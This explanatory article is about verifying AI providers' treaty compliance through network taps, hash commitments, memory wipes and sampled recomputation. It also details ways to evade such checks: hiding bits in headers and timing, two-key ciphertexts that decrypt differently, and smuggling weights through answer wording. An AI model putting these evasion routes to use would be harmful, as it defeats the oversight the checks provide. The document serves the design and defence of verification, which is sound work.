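# Who verifies a frontier AI provider's compliance: traffic certifiers, third-party recomputation and trust between rival states

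## The claims to be checked and the parties involved

In AI governance, verification means that an outside party checks whether a company or state running AI systems follows the rules it has accepted. For example, a company might declare that every answer leaving its data centre came from one approved model. The outside party has to test that claim without reading customers' private messages or seeing the inside of the model, which is the company's most valuable secret.

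The company in this example is the provider (technical papers say "prover") and the outside party is the verifier. Governments can fill either role. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the provider can be a private firm or a state, and the verifier can be a public body or an independent third party.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. Training is the long and expensive computation that sets the weights. Inference is the everyday use of the finished model to answer requests. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training, so a verifier with unrestricted access could check everything but could also steal the model.

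### Fixing data without revealing them

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects messages between customer and data centre, but it suits verification less well, because a stolen key would expose everything in an encrypted copy held by the verifier. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore keep confidential data inside the monitored building even when encrypted.

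Instead, the provider releases a hash of the data. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. The same data always give the same string, and changing one character gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find other data that produce the same string. Handing over a hash therefore commits the provider to the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the provider can no longer change the data but can later open the commitment at chosen positions.

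A Merkle tree lets a provider open one position in the committed data without revealing the rest. The provider cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. That final hash commits the provider to all the data. To open one piece, the provider shows the verifier that piece and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, and the verifier recomputes the path. For a billion pieces, the path is about thirty hashes long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses these trees to let a verifier check individual model weights while the others stay hidden.

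If a provider commits to data in January and produces them in June, the commitment shows that the data have not changed, but not that they were true or complete in the first place. A provider that commits only to its innocent traffic will pass every later check of those commitments, so the schemes below do not rely on the provider alone to keep the record.

### Five jobs inside "the verifier"

Cankaya's draft follows a single request through such a system. The request enters the data centre and the answer leaves it over a cable fitted with a recording device, which Cankaya calls a network tap. The tap hashes the passing bytes and sends out only the hashes. One can call such a device, or a party that does the same job, a network certifier, because it certifies a record of the traffic without reading the traffic. The provider keeps the bytes and writes a manifest, which lists the workload each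 stretch of traffic belongs to. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the provider to produce the data behind them.

The provider must then feed the matching data into an evaluation environment, a sealed facility that also needs the weights and the exact settings of the original run. Machines there check the data against the hashes, rerun the inference and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also screen the content for forbidden uses, and only a short verdict leaves the facility.

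"The verifier" here covers at least five jobs, and one party need not do them all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) separates some of them. Its device only captures evidence, while re-running workloads and judging compliance happen elsewhere. The case for splitting the jobs is that each offers different opportunities to cheat, whether for or against the provider.

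| Job | A holder who favours the provider could | A holder who favours the verifier could |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record | Leave traffic out, or let results slip past the device | Hide customers' data in the stream of hashes |
| Choosing the samples | Pick harmless records, or warn the provider which ones will come up | Aim at the records that reveal most about the business |
| Holding the weights | Load a different model from the one that served customers | Copy the model |
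| Running the recomputation | Report a match without doing the work | Leak secrets through the timing of results or through deliberate faults |
| Judging the result | Pass a forbidden use | Report violations that never happened, or run tests designed to extract secrets |

The possible losses differ greatly in size. A deliberate fault in the recomputation can pass one bit of information to the verifier, and Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on how often faults may occur. A biased sample can be replaced with a new one. If a party copies the model weights, the loss is permanent, so a party that holds them must be trusted far more than one that handles only hashes.

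The verifier, like the provider, may need to keep secrets when judging compliance. A test for knowledge of biological weapons, for example, may itself contain such knowledge (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*). A provider that knows the tests in advance can also prepare a model to pass them while defeating their purpose.

### Which claims need which evidence

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five things outsiders could check: how much computing capacity a party has, whether its systems follow declared protocols, which data it used, where its systems run, and whether they serve a particular sector such as health care or the military. The evidence for these claims ranges from a count of chips to the content of individual conversations.

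A cap on how much computing power a party may own is among the easier limits to verify, because the verifier does not need to know what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier needs only a declaration of what the party owns and a way to find undeclared clusters.

Claims about how much computing a party *used*, for instance that no training run exceeded a set number of operations, depend on evidence about individual workloads as well as totals. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines a verifier with a perfect, unforgeable power meter outside the machines. The operator still controls the number formats, clock speeds and idle states, so the same power reading can correspond to different amounts of work. The analysis also has to assume that the declared computation ran, because a power meter cannot confirm it.

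Checking only whether a data centre is running inference or training is a middle option that could provide useful information without much intrusion. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this check as the ideal, but adds that an agreement should permit some training, such as small runs or runs in safe and narrow fields. Monitoring must then establish that only approved workloads are running, which a two-way classification cannot do. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction too coarse for most of the rules they have in view, especially as developers increasingly train models on text that other models generate. A data centre that runs only inference may therefore be producing training data for a prohibited successor model.

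Which model ran, and for what purpose, are questions about individual workloads, and the evidence needed to answer them depends on how the claim is worded. The verifier can check "This answer came from the approved model" by running that one computation again. "Every answer came from the approved model" also means that no answer came from anywhere else, so checking it requires a complete record of what left the data centre. If the claim covers a whole company or country, the verifier must also search for hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues divide the full task into four parts: checking that declared work ran as declared, that it was allowed, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheat will choose whichever part the verifier watches least, so strong checks on the other three help little.

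A method based on samples also cannot verify "every" in the literal sense, because it can put an upper limit on the share of false answers but cannot rule out a single one. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because smaller violations cannot be distinguished from statistical noise.

Permitted use is the hardest claim to check. An approved model uses the same weights and code whether it writes a fraudulent letter or an honest one, and only the content differs. Cankaya treats forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to detect, and reasons that a system able to catch it would also catch unapproved models and secret training. In the draft, Cankaya therefore asks for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, and expects totals to be insufficient for the rules that governments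 are likely to want. Nobody has yet tested this design judgement in a working system, and Cankaya invites readers to say whether it asks too much. If states do not trust the monitoring, the alternative in *The Closing Window* is to open all workloads to view. The last resort is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which is easy to check but leaves the chips earning nothing.

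### Deterring a party that wants to stay hidden

No arrangement of this kind catches every violation. Whether it needs to depends on the sort of cheat it faces, and most of the proposals borrow their answer from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) observed that cryptographers mostly considered two extremes: parties that follow the rules but snoop, and parties that will do anything at all. Protocols that guard only against snooping are efficient but weak, while those that guard against any behaviour are strong but often too inefficient to use. Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate case, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They thought this described much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy.

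Their definition measures the protection by a deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy leads to successful cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × *p*. A cheat may well still succeed, since the definition guarantees only that it risks being caught.

That concession saves much work. In one of the protocols, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other party opens all but one to check that they were prepared correctly. With three copies, and each input split into three shares, the deterrence factor is 1/2. With ten copies and ten shares, it rises to about 9/10. Random challenges to an AI provider use the same idea, since opening some records deters the provider from cheating on the others.

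According to Cankaya, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which two rival states agree to pause AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each state, cheating undetected is worth 3.2, and cheating that is detected in time is worth 1.0, because the other side resumes the race. A state therefore gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 by cheating undetected, and loses 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2 if it is caught rather than getting away with it. To deter cheating, the chance of detecting it in time must exceed 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the national values behind them.

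The one-in-three chance of detection needed for deterrence depends heavily on what happens after a state is caught. Suppose the state keeps part of its advantage and ends up with 2.0 instead of 1.0. The loss from getting caught falls to 1.2, and the necessary chance of detection rises to 58%. If the state ends up with more than 2.5, even certain detection will not deter it. Aumann and Lindell make the same point with a bank robber who may keep the money after arrest, and the strictest version of their definition requires that a detected cheat learn nothing.

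Deterring cheating is also different from preventing it. At Gan's threshold, a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Better monitoring would lower that figure, but at the price Gan assumes, neither state would pay for more than about a 49% chance of detection within the first year. Detection also helps only while the other side can still respond. In the model, a trailing state needs 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of a pause, but only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, as both sides accumulate chips.

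This reasoning depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a failed check points to cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that unexplained differences between an original output and its recomputation give a provider plausible deniability, and a provider that can blame rounding errors has less to fear from any given check. The second is that the provider wants to avoid detection. A state that has decided to leave an agreement openly is no longer a covert adversary, so the risk of detection does not deter it.

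### A company and its regulator, or two rival states

A regulator that checks a company has the legal power to demand documents, hire experts and impose penalties, and it has little use for a copy of the model's weights. The European Union's AI Office, for example, contracts outside evaluators, including METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that METR supports the Office's methods for assessing loss-of-control risk.

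Commercial technology may also be good enough for this setting. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, lets two parties run agreed code on their data without showing it to each other. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a check of this kind. Harack thinks such tools are enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

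Most of these supports are missing between rival states. Each state is both provider and verifier, and no court has authority over them. Cankaya designs for the worst case, in which each government colludes with all of its own companies. The provider's cloud operator, chip supplier and AI developer may then all help to conceal a violation. Inspectors sent by the verifier may be working for the provider's commercial competitors, and stealing the weights becomes a goal in itself. A private auditor from either country has the same problem, since its own government can pressure it.

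Collusion also blurs responsibility, because a government can claim ignorance when one of its companies breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments to report violations. A host government should normally notice a violation on its territory before a foreign verifier does, so its silence would count as a sign of complicity. This test is rough, because the government may have missed the violation.

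Nuclear arms control offers two precedents for who does the verifying. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency acts as a third party for many states. An AI agreement that relied on a third party would need one that both sides accept as honest and able to keep secrets, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that such a party may be hard to identify.

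## Recording traffic without reading it

Rival states that cannot agree on a third party need a way to record traffic without one. The provider's own server logs cannot serve as the record. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes such logs as self-certifying, because the company that writes them could also alter them.

Researchers have not settled on a name for an independent recorder. Cankaya uses "network tap", Cankaya and colleagues use "Secure Gateway Device", and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 design, uses "verifier interlock". The "certificate generator" in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* instead sits inside the machine that runs the model and signs a statement about each answer, so anyone who relies on the statement must trust that machine's security chip.

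### From request to hash

Networks carry data in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the content, and a header with the addresses and numbers that route it to its destination. When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the packets cross the tapped link mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands. The tap does not sort them. It takes a group of packets at a time, hashes their payloads and sends the hash out over a separate optical fibre. It processes the chatbot's answer the same way on its way out.

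Both parties receive each hash at almost the same moment, and each records the time. The tap doesn't send its own timestamps, because a rigged tap could hide data in the last digits of a very precise time. The provider then hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results match exactly what the tap sent.

This check is possible only because the tap sends nothing but hashes. A hash has one correct value, so it can't carry a hidden message, and the provider can confirm every bit that reaches the verifier. Sending only hashes also avoids the risk of a stolen key, since not even encrypted messages leave the site.

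The provider writes the manifest and keeps the payloads for as long as the agreement requires. The hashes alone are hard to interpret because the tap cuts the traffic without regard to where one answer ends and the next begins. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, a word fragment that a language model produces as it writes. The provider sends an answer of 120 tokens, then one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the provider must supply both prompts and both answers, because nobody can rebuild the 150 packets without them.

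Cankaya proposes two versions of the manifest. The private version, which the verifier never sees, contains the tokens and, if the parties wish, some intermediate values of the computation. The evaluation environment can check all of these. The public version gives the verifier coarse labels, for example that one range of hashes is an answer to a prompt and the next is a file download. Without labels, the verifier would have to challenge stretches of traffic long enough to contain complete files. The provider could lie in the labels, but a challenge can disprove each lie. *If you can't trust then verify* explains, in a plain-language account of the scheme, that the verifier chooses what to challenge, either by using the manifest or at random.

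### The Secure Gateway Device

A tap that only hashes payloads would miss messages hidden elsewhere in the traffic. The sender can choose the values of some header fields, such as the port number, which labels a connection. A sender who uses port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1 transmits one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at a thousand requests per second. Senders can also encode messages in the gaps between packets.

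Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to hash the traffic and remove these hiding places. It combines an active tap with a passive tap. The active tap interrupts the cable, takes in each packet and sends out a cleaned version. Network researchers call a device that does this an active warden. The passive tap is a piece of glass that splits the light in a fibre, so a second party receives a copy of the traffic but cannot interfere with the original.

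The warden overwrites the free header fields with random values. They have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them could hijack connections. But a party that chose the values alone could hide messages in them, so the two sides choose them together by a coin-flip protocol:

1. The provider's machine and the verifier's machine each pick a number and send the other a hash of it.
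2. Once both hashes have arrived, both machines reveal their numbers.
3. The two numbers, combined bit by bit, give the value that the warden must use.

Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before it saw the other's. The machines prepare long lists of values in advance, so no packet has to wait for one. Both sides observe the cleaned traffic through splitters and confirm that the warden used the agreed values in the agreed order. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the signal a sender could encode in their timing.

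The verifier supplies the processor that hashes the payloads. The provider has good reason to worry about this processor, since it handles readable traffic and has a line to the outside. A splitter therefore gives the provider a copy of everything the processor sends, and the provider recalculates the hashes. The hashes then pass through a device that the provider controls, which retransmits them with new light and timing to remove any signal the processor may have hidden in either. The verifier's processor checks the device's output through another splitter to make sure that no hash has changed.

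With this arrangement, the only parts both sides have to trust are optical parts, not processors. The optical parts contain no logic, and inspectors can examine them. The provider may still worry that an active tap made by the verifier might alter customers' traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a 2026 research note by Cankaya, proposes placing splitters before and after the tap so that the provider can compare what went in with what came out.

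The device narrows the hidden channels but does not close them all. The provider can still send a signal by choosing when connections open and close. It can also fake hardware failures and choose where an answer breaks off, a method that Cankaya and colleagues estimate could carry about a thousand bits a day for 200,000 chips. Temperature readings and similar diagnostics cannot be recomputed, so the agreement has to limit how many the provider may send out.

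The largest channel by far is the wording of the answers. Recomputation that tolerates small differences leaves the provider about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. For 200,000 chips at full load, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls every answer. The channel shrinks only as recomputation becomes more exact, so a recorder alone cannot solve this problem. The recorder also does not limit hidden messages in prompts, because customers may write whatever they like.

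### Encrypted traffic

Much internet traffic is encrypted, and what a tap records depends on where the encryption ends. Cankaya and colleagues describe encrypted packets that arrive at the building and pass through a gateway inside that decrypts them. They would place their device just behind this gateway. In a research note, Cankaya and co-authors instead expect that the provider's servers elsewhere have often removed the customer's encryption before the traffic reaches the building. Both arrangements probably exist, though the note's authors acknowledge that they had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre. An agreement therefore has to specify which form of the traffic the tap records.

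| What goes into the record | Who must keep what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The ciphertext itself | The verifier keeps the ciphertext, the provider the keys | A stolen key exposes the whole record |
| Hashes of the ciphertext | The verifier keeps hashes, the provider the ciphertext (or a way to rebuild it) and the keys | Without the keys, nobody can open the record |
| Hashes of unencrypted traffic | The verifier keeps hashes, the provider the plaintext | The tap handles readable data, and the verifier may guess short messages |

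A further weakness is that neither record of ciphertext proves what the original message said. A hash, for example, proves only which ciphertext crossed the cable. Common encryption modes, including AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, which protect much of the web, stretch the key into a long stream of random-looking bits and combine it with the message. They also add a tag, a check value that exposes tampering by anyone who lacks the key. But someone who picks two keys in advance can construct one ciphertext whose tag is valid under both and which decrypts to a different message under each.

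At any point where one of the two messages is meaningful, the other is generally gibberish, so the trick works best with file formats that skip unreadable stretches. A dishonest provider could give one key to an accomplice, who reads the forbidden file, and later give the other key to the evaluation environment. The evaluation environment would find that the ciphertext matches the recorded hash, the tag is valid and the decrypted file is harmless.

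An encrypted record is therefore evidence only if it can be decrypted to just one plaintext. One way to ensure this is key-committing encryption, which ties each ciphertext to a single key, for example by attaching a suitable hash of the key, so that any other key fails the check. The other is to commit separately to the plaintext when the traffic passes. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that does this, in which independent operators run models and others check them. The operator publishes the ciphertext with a signed receipt that commits the operator to hashes of the input and output.

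Both remedies hold the provider to a single account of the traffic. They cannot stop an accomplice from decrypting with a second key and ignoring the failed check, but the provider's own account would then have to contain the gibberish, and recomputing the model's answer would not reproduce it. The trick still works for uploaded files and other data that nobody can recompute.

The choice of keys can carry a hidden message, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating keys by the same coin-flip protocol as the header values. This would also determine in advance which key opens each part of the record.

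All of this assumes that the provider has the keys. With confidential computing, which can hide data even from the machine's operator, the provider may never have them, and nobody can decrypt the traffic once the session ends. The parties would then have to leave the tapped links unencrypted or let an active tap decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passes. Cankaya's research note reports that Nvidia is moving towards encrypted links between its chips, while Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between theirs.

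### How much to hash and what to keep

A verifier cannot reverse a hash of unencrypted traffic, but it can hash likely messages and look for a match. A language model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covers a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier can read every answer in full using a table of 200,000 hashes.

Longer messages are harder to guess, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long they need to be. A Bitcoin-mining chip computes about 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. A message of *n* tokens has 200,000ⁿ possibilities, so the chip could try every message of up to 3.9 tokens in that time. Real text is more predictable. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, the limit rises to about 7. The team therefore recommends at least 10 tokens per message, or one hash for every 100 packets, which makes guessing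 infeasible. Unpredictable details in the payload, such as the exact time of the answer, would also defeat the attack.

Larger groups save storage but make each challenge require more computation. One hash for a month of traffic would take up almost no space, but the evaluation environment would have to rerun the whole month to check it.

At the other extreme, the team estimated the storage needed for one hash per token in a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. The verifier would store about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The provider would store about 1,260 petabytes of payloads, because the usual streaming format wraps every token in about 200 bytes of packaging. At €500 per 28-terabyte disk, the provider's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. Bundled tokens, compression and larger groups could reduce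 these volumes by several orders of magnitude.

Instead of storing the traffic, the provider could regenerate it when challenged, but it would have to reproduce every byte to match the hash. Ordinary network software does not divide data into packets the same way each time. Cankaya reports that a purpose-built replacement can, citing research that was still unpublished when the draft appeared. Providers also rarely keep random header values, which is a reason to hash only the payloads. For traffic at the edge of the building, storage is cheap enough that the provider has little need to regenerate it.

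### Why training is harder to cover than inference

Tapping the network at the edge of the building covers all traffic with the outside world and takes few devices. Taps around smaller groups of servers cost more, but they show which group did the work. For inference, Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred chips. A model fits inside a group of that size, so the heavy traffic between chips stays within the group, and only prompts, answers and files cross the tap.

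Cankaya's research note estimates that a group of 256 chips produces about 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, this is 0.77 gigabits per second, which a cheap network card can handle. A data centre of 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Because real traffic may be much heavier, the note plans for 100 times that volume. The parts would then cost $885,000, which covers some 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. That is about 0.01% of the cost of Colossus 1, a data centre of this size that xAI built for about $9.3 billion. The estimate excludes guards, inspections and any other measures to keep the provider from running a second, unrecorded cable.

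The delay from an active tap at the edge is also tolerable, since a model takes tens of milliseconds to produce each token. An outage is more serious, because a broken tap cuts off a group of 256 chips, which can earn about $100,000 a day, from its customers.

Training needs many more chips, which constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. If a group of 256 chips is part of a larger training run, its links to the other groups can carry about 205 terabits per second, more than 200,000 times the group's traffic when it serves customers. No tap could record all of that traffic, and the provider could not store it. The parties could put the whole training cluster inside one perimeter and tap only its edge, but the record would then contain almost nothing about the training.

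The research note proposes recording random samples instead. A passive splitter on every link between groups feeds an optical switch, which connects one link at a time to the recording hardware. The provider cannot predict which link comes next. One captured gradient is enough to identify the computation that produced it, because it contains so many numbers that another computation is unlikely to produce the same ones. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2% of the group's price, and up to about 1.5% where the existing optics do not suit splitters. Tapping the links to the storage system as well, to show which models and datasets are loaded, would add another 0.3% to 0.5%.

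These estimates hold only for optical fibre. Within a rack, chips often communicate over copper, which cannot be split passively. A copper tap must receive and resend the signal electronically, and it requires the manufacturer's cooperation. More and more work fits inside these racks. Google's chips pose a similar problem on a larger scale. A single group can exceed 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier training run could finish without any of its traffic crossing a tap between groups. For now, traffic records give much stronger evidence about inference than about training.

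### Taps already in service

Stock exchanges and telephone companies have used network taps for years. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt that copy, time-stamp and store the traffic on its trading network, partly because European financial rules require time-stamped records. According to Cankaya, roughly 100 US service providers use a passive probe from one supplier to meet their legal duty to assist with police wiretaps.

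These cases show that taps can capture fast traffic without loss, and that the evidence is reliable even where people have a motive to hide what they do. They are less informative about rival states. An exchange or a police force is allowed to read what it records, operates under a law that binds everyone concerned, and does not have to prove to a hostile government that its equipment leaks nothing.

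Nobody has yet built the Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, far below the speed of a real link. Some of its parts are further along. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build an active warden for fast links, but their design assumes that everyone trusts the warden's owner. A version hardwired into a programmable chip would be harder to attack through software, but it does not yet exist. Cankaya's team expects a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that a full system, with special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a shared facility for the checks, could be ready within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

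Field tests are only beginning. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 16-chip system in a government-funded research institute, which an independent team will try to break. The network equipment there will commit to measurements of the traffic but will not retain the full content, so the test will not show whether recording complete payloads works. Lucid Computing also cites a review of the field by the engineering firm Amodo Design, which graded the work on secure tap installation as not on track. This is a serious gap, because even a well-designed tap fails if the provider can route a cable around it.

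### Work that leaves no traffic

A complete record of the cable's traffic still misses work whose results never leave the building. A provider could train a forbidden model and keep it on the data centre's own disks until the agreement ends. It could also run a long secret computation and send out only a brief conclusion, which would fit through the small channels that remain. Information can also bypass the cable, for instance by radio, so the building needs physical monitoring too. Taps cover only the sites where they are installed, and one reader of the online version of Cankaya's draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, objects that burdensome monitoring would drive both innocent and forbidden work to other hardware.

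Checks on the machines' memory could supplement the taps. In a memory challenge, the verifier requests a randomly chosen piece of the data a machine is supposed to hold, such as the weights of the declared model, and times the reply. A prompt reply shows that the data are in that machine. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own working memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, whereas fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Timing errors on a well-tuned connection range from tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so the verifier should be able to detect the difference. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated this between neighbouring servers.

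A memory wipe uses the same method to show that a machine holds nothing else. The provider fills all the memory with numbers the verifier specified, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. If the numbers occupy all the space, no secret model can remain. The provider has to fill all the memory at once, because otherwise it could move hidden data around during the wipe.

The simplest way to fill the memory is to send random numbers over the network, but Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take two to three hours for the 500 terabytes in a rack. The firm therefore lets the machine compute the numbers from a short seed. A machine could then cheat by leaving part of its memory unfilled and computing the missing numbers on request. To prevent this, each number is a hash of earlier ones, and the verifier asks only for those that take a long chain of hashes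 to recompute. Each number requested from working memory takes at least 65,536 hashes. In the firm's tests, the processor could compute only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for a reply, so a cheating machine would answer too late.

This security makes the calculation slow, because the machine has to compute many intermediate hashes that it does not keep. Filling 130 gibibytes of memory in one piece would have taken about 61 hours, so Amodo Design divided the memory into smaller pieces and filled them in parallel. Based on tests on one generation of Nvidia hardware, it estimates that a server of the next generation, the GB200, would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. This estimate comes from a corrected analysis, because an earlier version left out part of the security requirement.

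Disks take much longer to wipe. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, and wiping a GB200 server with 15 terabytes of disks could take more than 24 hours. Frequent wipes would be practical only if the disks were faster or were outside the monitored group of servers. The firm plans to study the second option.

A wipe always misses some memory, because the operating system and drivers must keep running. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* treats this as a reason to doubt that wipes are practical, since more than 99.99% of a rack's memory must be wiped before the verifier can be confident that no saved copy of a half-trained model survives. Amodo Design believes it can keep the unwiped part below one gibibyte. On a server with 15 terabytes of disks, that would be about 0.007%, just inside the limit. The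 firm has not come close to this on AI hardware so far. Its most complete wipe was on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, where it overwrote the attached drive and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory.

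## Choosing samples and running them again

A record of traffic proves little until someone tests it. Rerunning every recorded request could take much of a second data centre, so the verifier tests a random sample. Checking the hash of a challenged record gives a definite answer, but two runs of the same model often differ slightly even when the provider is honest, so the verifier also needs a way to tell harmless differences from cheating.

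### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* records at random. Each check lands on an honest record with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a provider misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,000 records at random gives a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one misreported record. As long as the total number of records is much larger than the sample, that chance is almost the same for a trillion records as for ten million, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

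Detecting false records takes more checks when they make up a smaller share of the total. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection and for a 32% chance, the level that deters cheating in Gan's illustrative model.

| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 32% chance of drawing one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 29 |
| 1% | 39 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 386 | 2,995 |
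| 0.01% | 3,857 | 29,956 |

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya estimates the computing needed for 3,200 checks on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The average request and its answer total about 6,000 tokens, according to usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Each weight takes about two arithmetic operations per token, so the checks need 2 × 100 billion × 6,000 × 3,200 operations, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Processing one day of OpenRouter's traffic on a model of that size would take about 100,000 times as many operations.

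These figures assume that one false record is enough to raise an alarm. A verifier that wants several suspicious records first must check more. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated that if 1% of messages are false, 460 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one false message. Finding at least 100 with the same confidence takes 12,460 checks.

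### What a random sample misses

Sampling detects frequent cheating but usually misses rare violations. If a provider secretly runs a banned model for a thousandth of its traffic, 3,000 checks will probably catch it. Sampling will almost certainly miss a single user who asks an approved model for help with a nerve agent. If that is the only forbidden request among a billion, 3,000 checks have a 0.0003% chance of drawing it, and the verifier would have to check 950 million requests for a 95% chance.

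The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, and they may not be, because servers process requests in batches. Cankaya's 3,200 checks consist of 50 whole batches of 64 requests. The paper treats all 3,200 as independent, which gives a 96% chance of catching 0.1% misreporting. That is correct if the false records are scattered across the batches. But if the provider runs one whole batch in every thousand on a different model, the 64 records in each batch are either all accurate or all false. The verifier then has only 50 independent draws, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

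The verifier could avoid this by drawing one request from each of 3,200 batches. Cankaya's experiments suggest that this would work, because the result for one request depended on how many others shared its batch but never on what they contained. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible exception in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. In these models, other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks have room for a token, so the verifier might have to rerun the whole batch.

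A provider that cheats has good reason to concentrate its cheating in a small part of the work, where random checks are less likely to find it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on the customer's data. The company divides the job into blocks and commits to the numbers at the edges of each block. In one example, the company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, and a customer who checks 10 has a 65% chance of detecting it. If the company can fit its tampering into 10 blocks, the same 10 checks catch it less than 10% of the time. Smaller blocks help the customer, who can then spread the same amount of checking over more independently chosen blocks.

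### Keeping the draw unpredictable

A provider that knows which records the verifier will draw can be honest about those and cheat on the rest, so the verifier must choose only after the provider has committed to its records. Jin and colleagues warn that if the verifier starts checking committed records while a job is still running, the provider can watch when the evaluation machines start up and work out how often the verifier looks, and perhaps where. They recommend waiting until the provider has made all its commitments. A chatbot service runs indefinitely, so its verifier would have to close the record at intervals, say every night, and draw only from closed periods.

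Rinberg and colleagues require that the provider can neither predict nor influence which records are drawn, and they suggest drawing them inside a sealed processor. Rival states may not both trust such a processor. The coin-flip protocol that sets the header values at the tap would also work for drawing records, and it would stop the verifier from picking records for the business secrets in them.

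A verifier who can only draw samples at random cannot follow up a suspicion. Targeted checks can also be far more efficient. Jin and colleagues argue that a customer looking for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone plants through the training data) need only check the first block of each training step. An agreement could allow a small quota of targeted challenges alongside the random ones.

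### Why a second run can give different digits

Computers store the numbers inside a model with only a few significant digits and round after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

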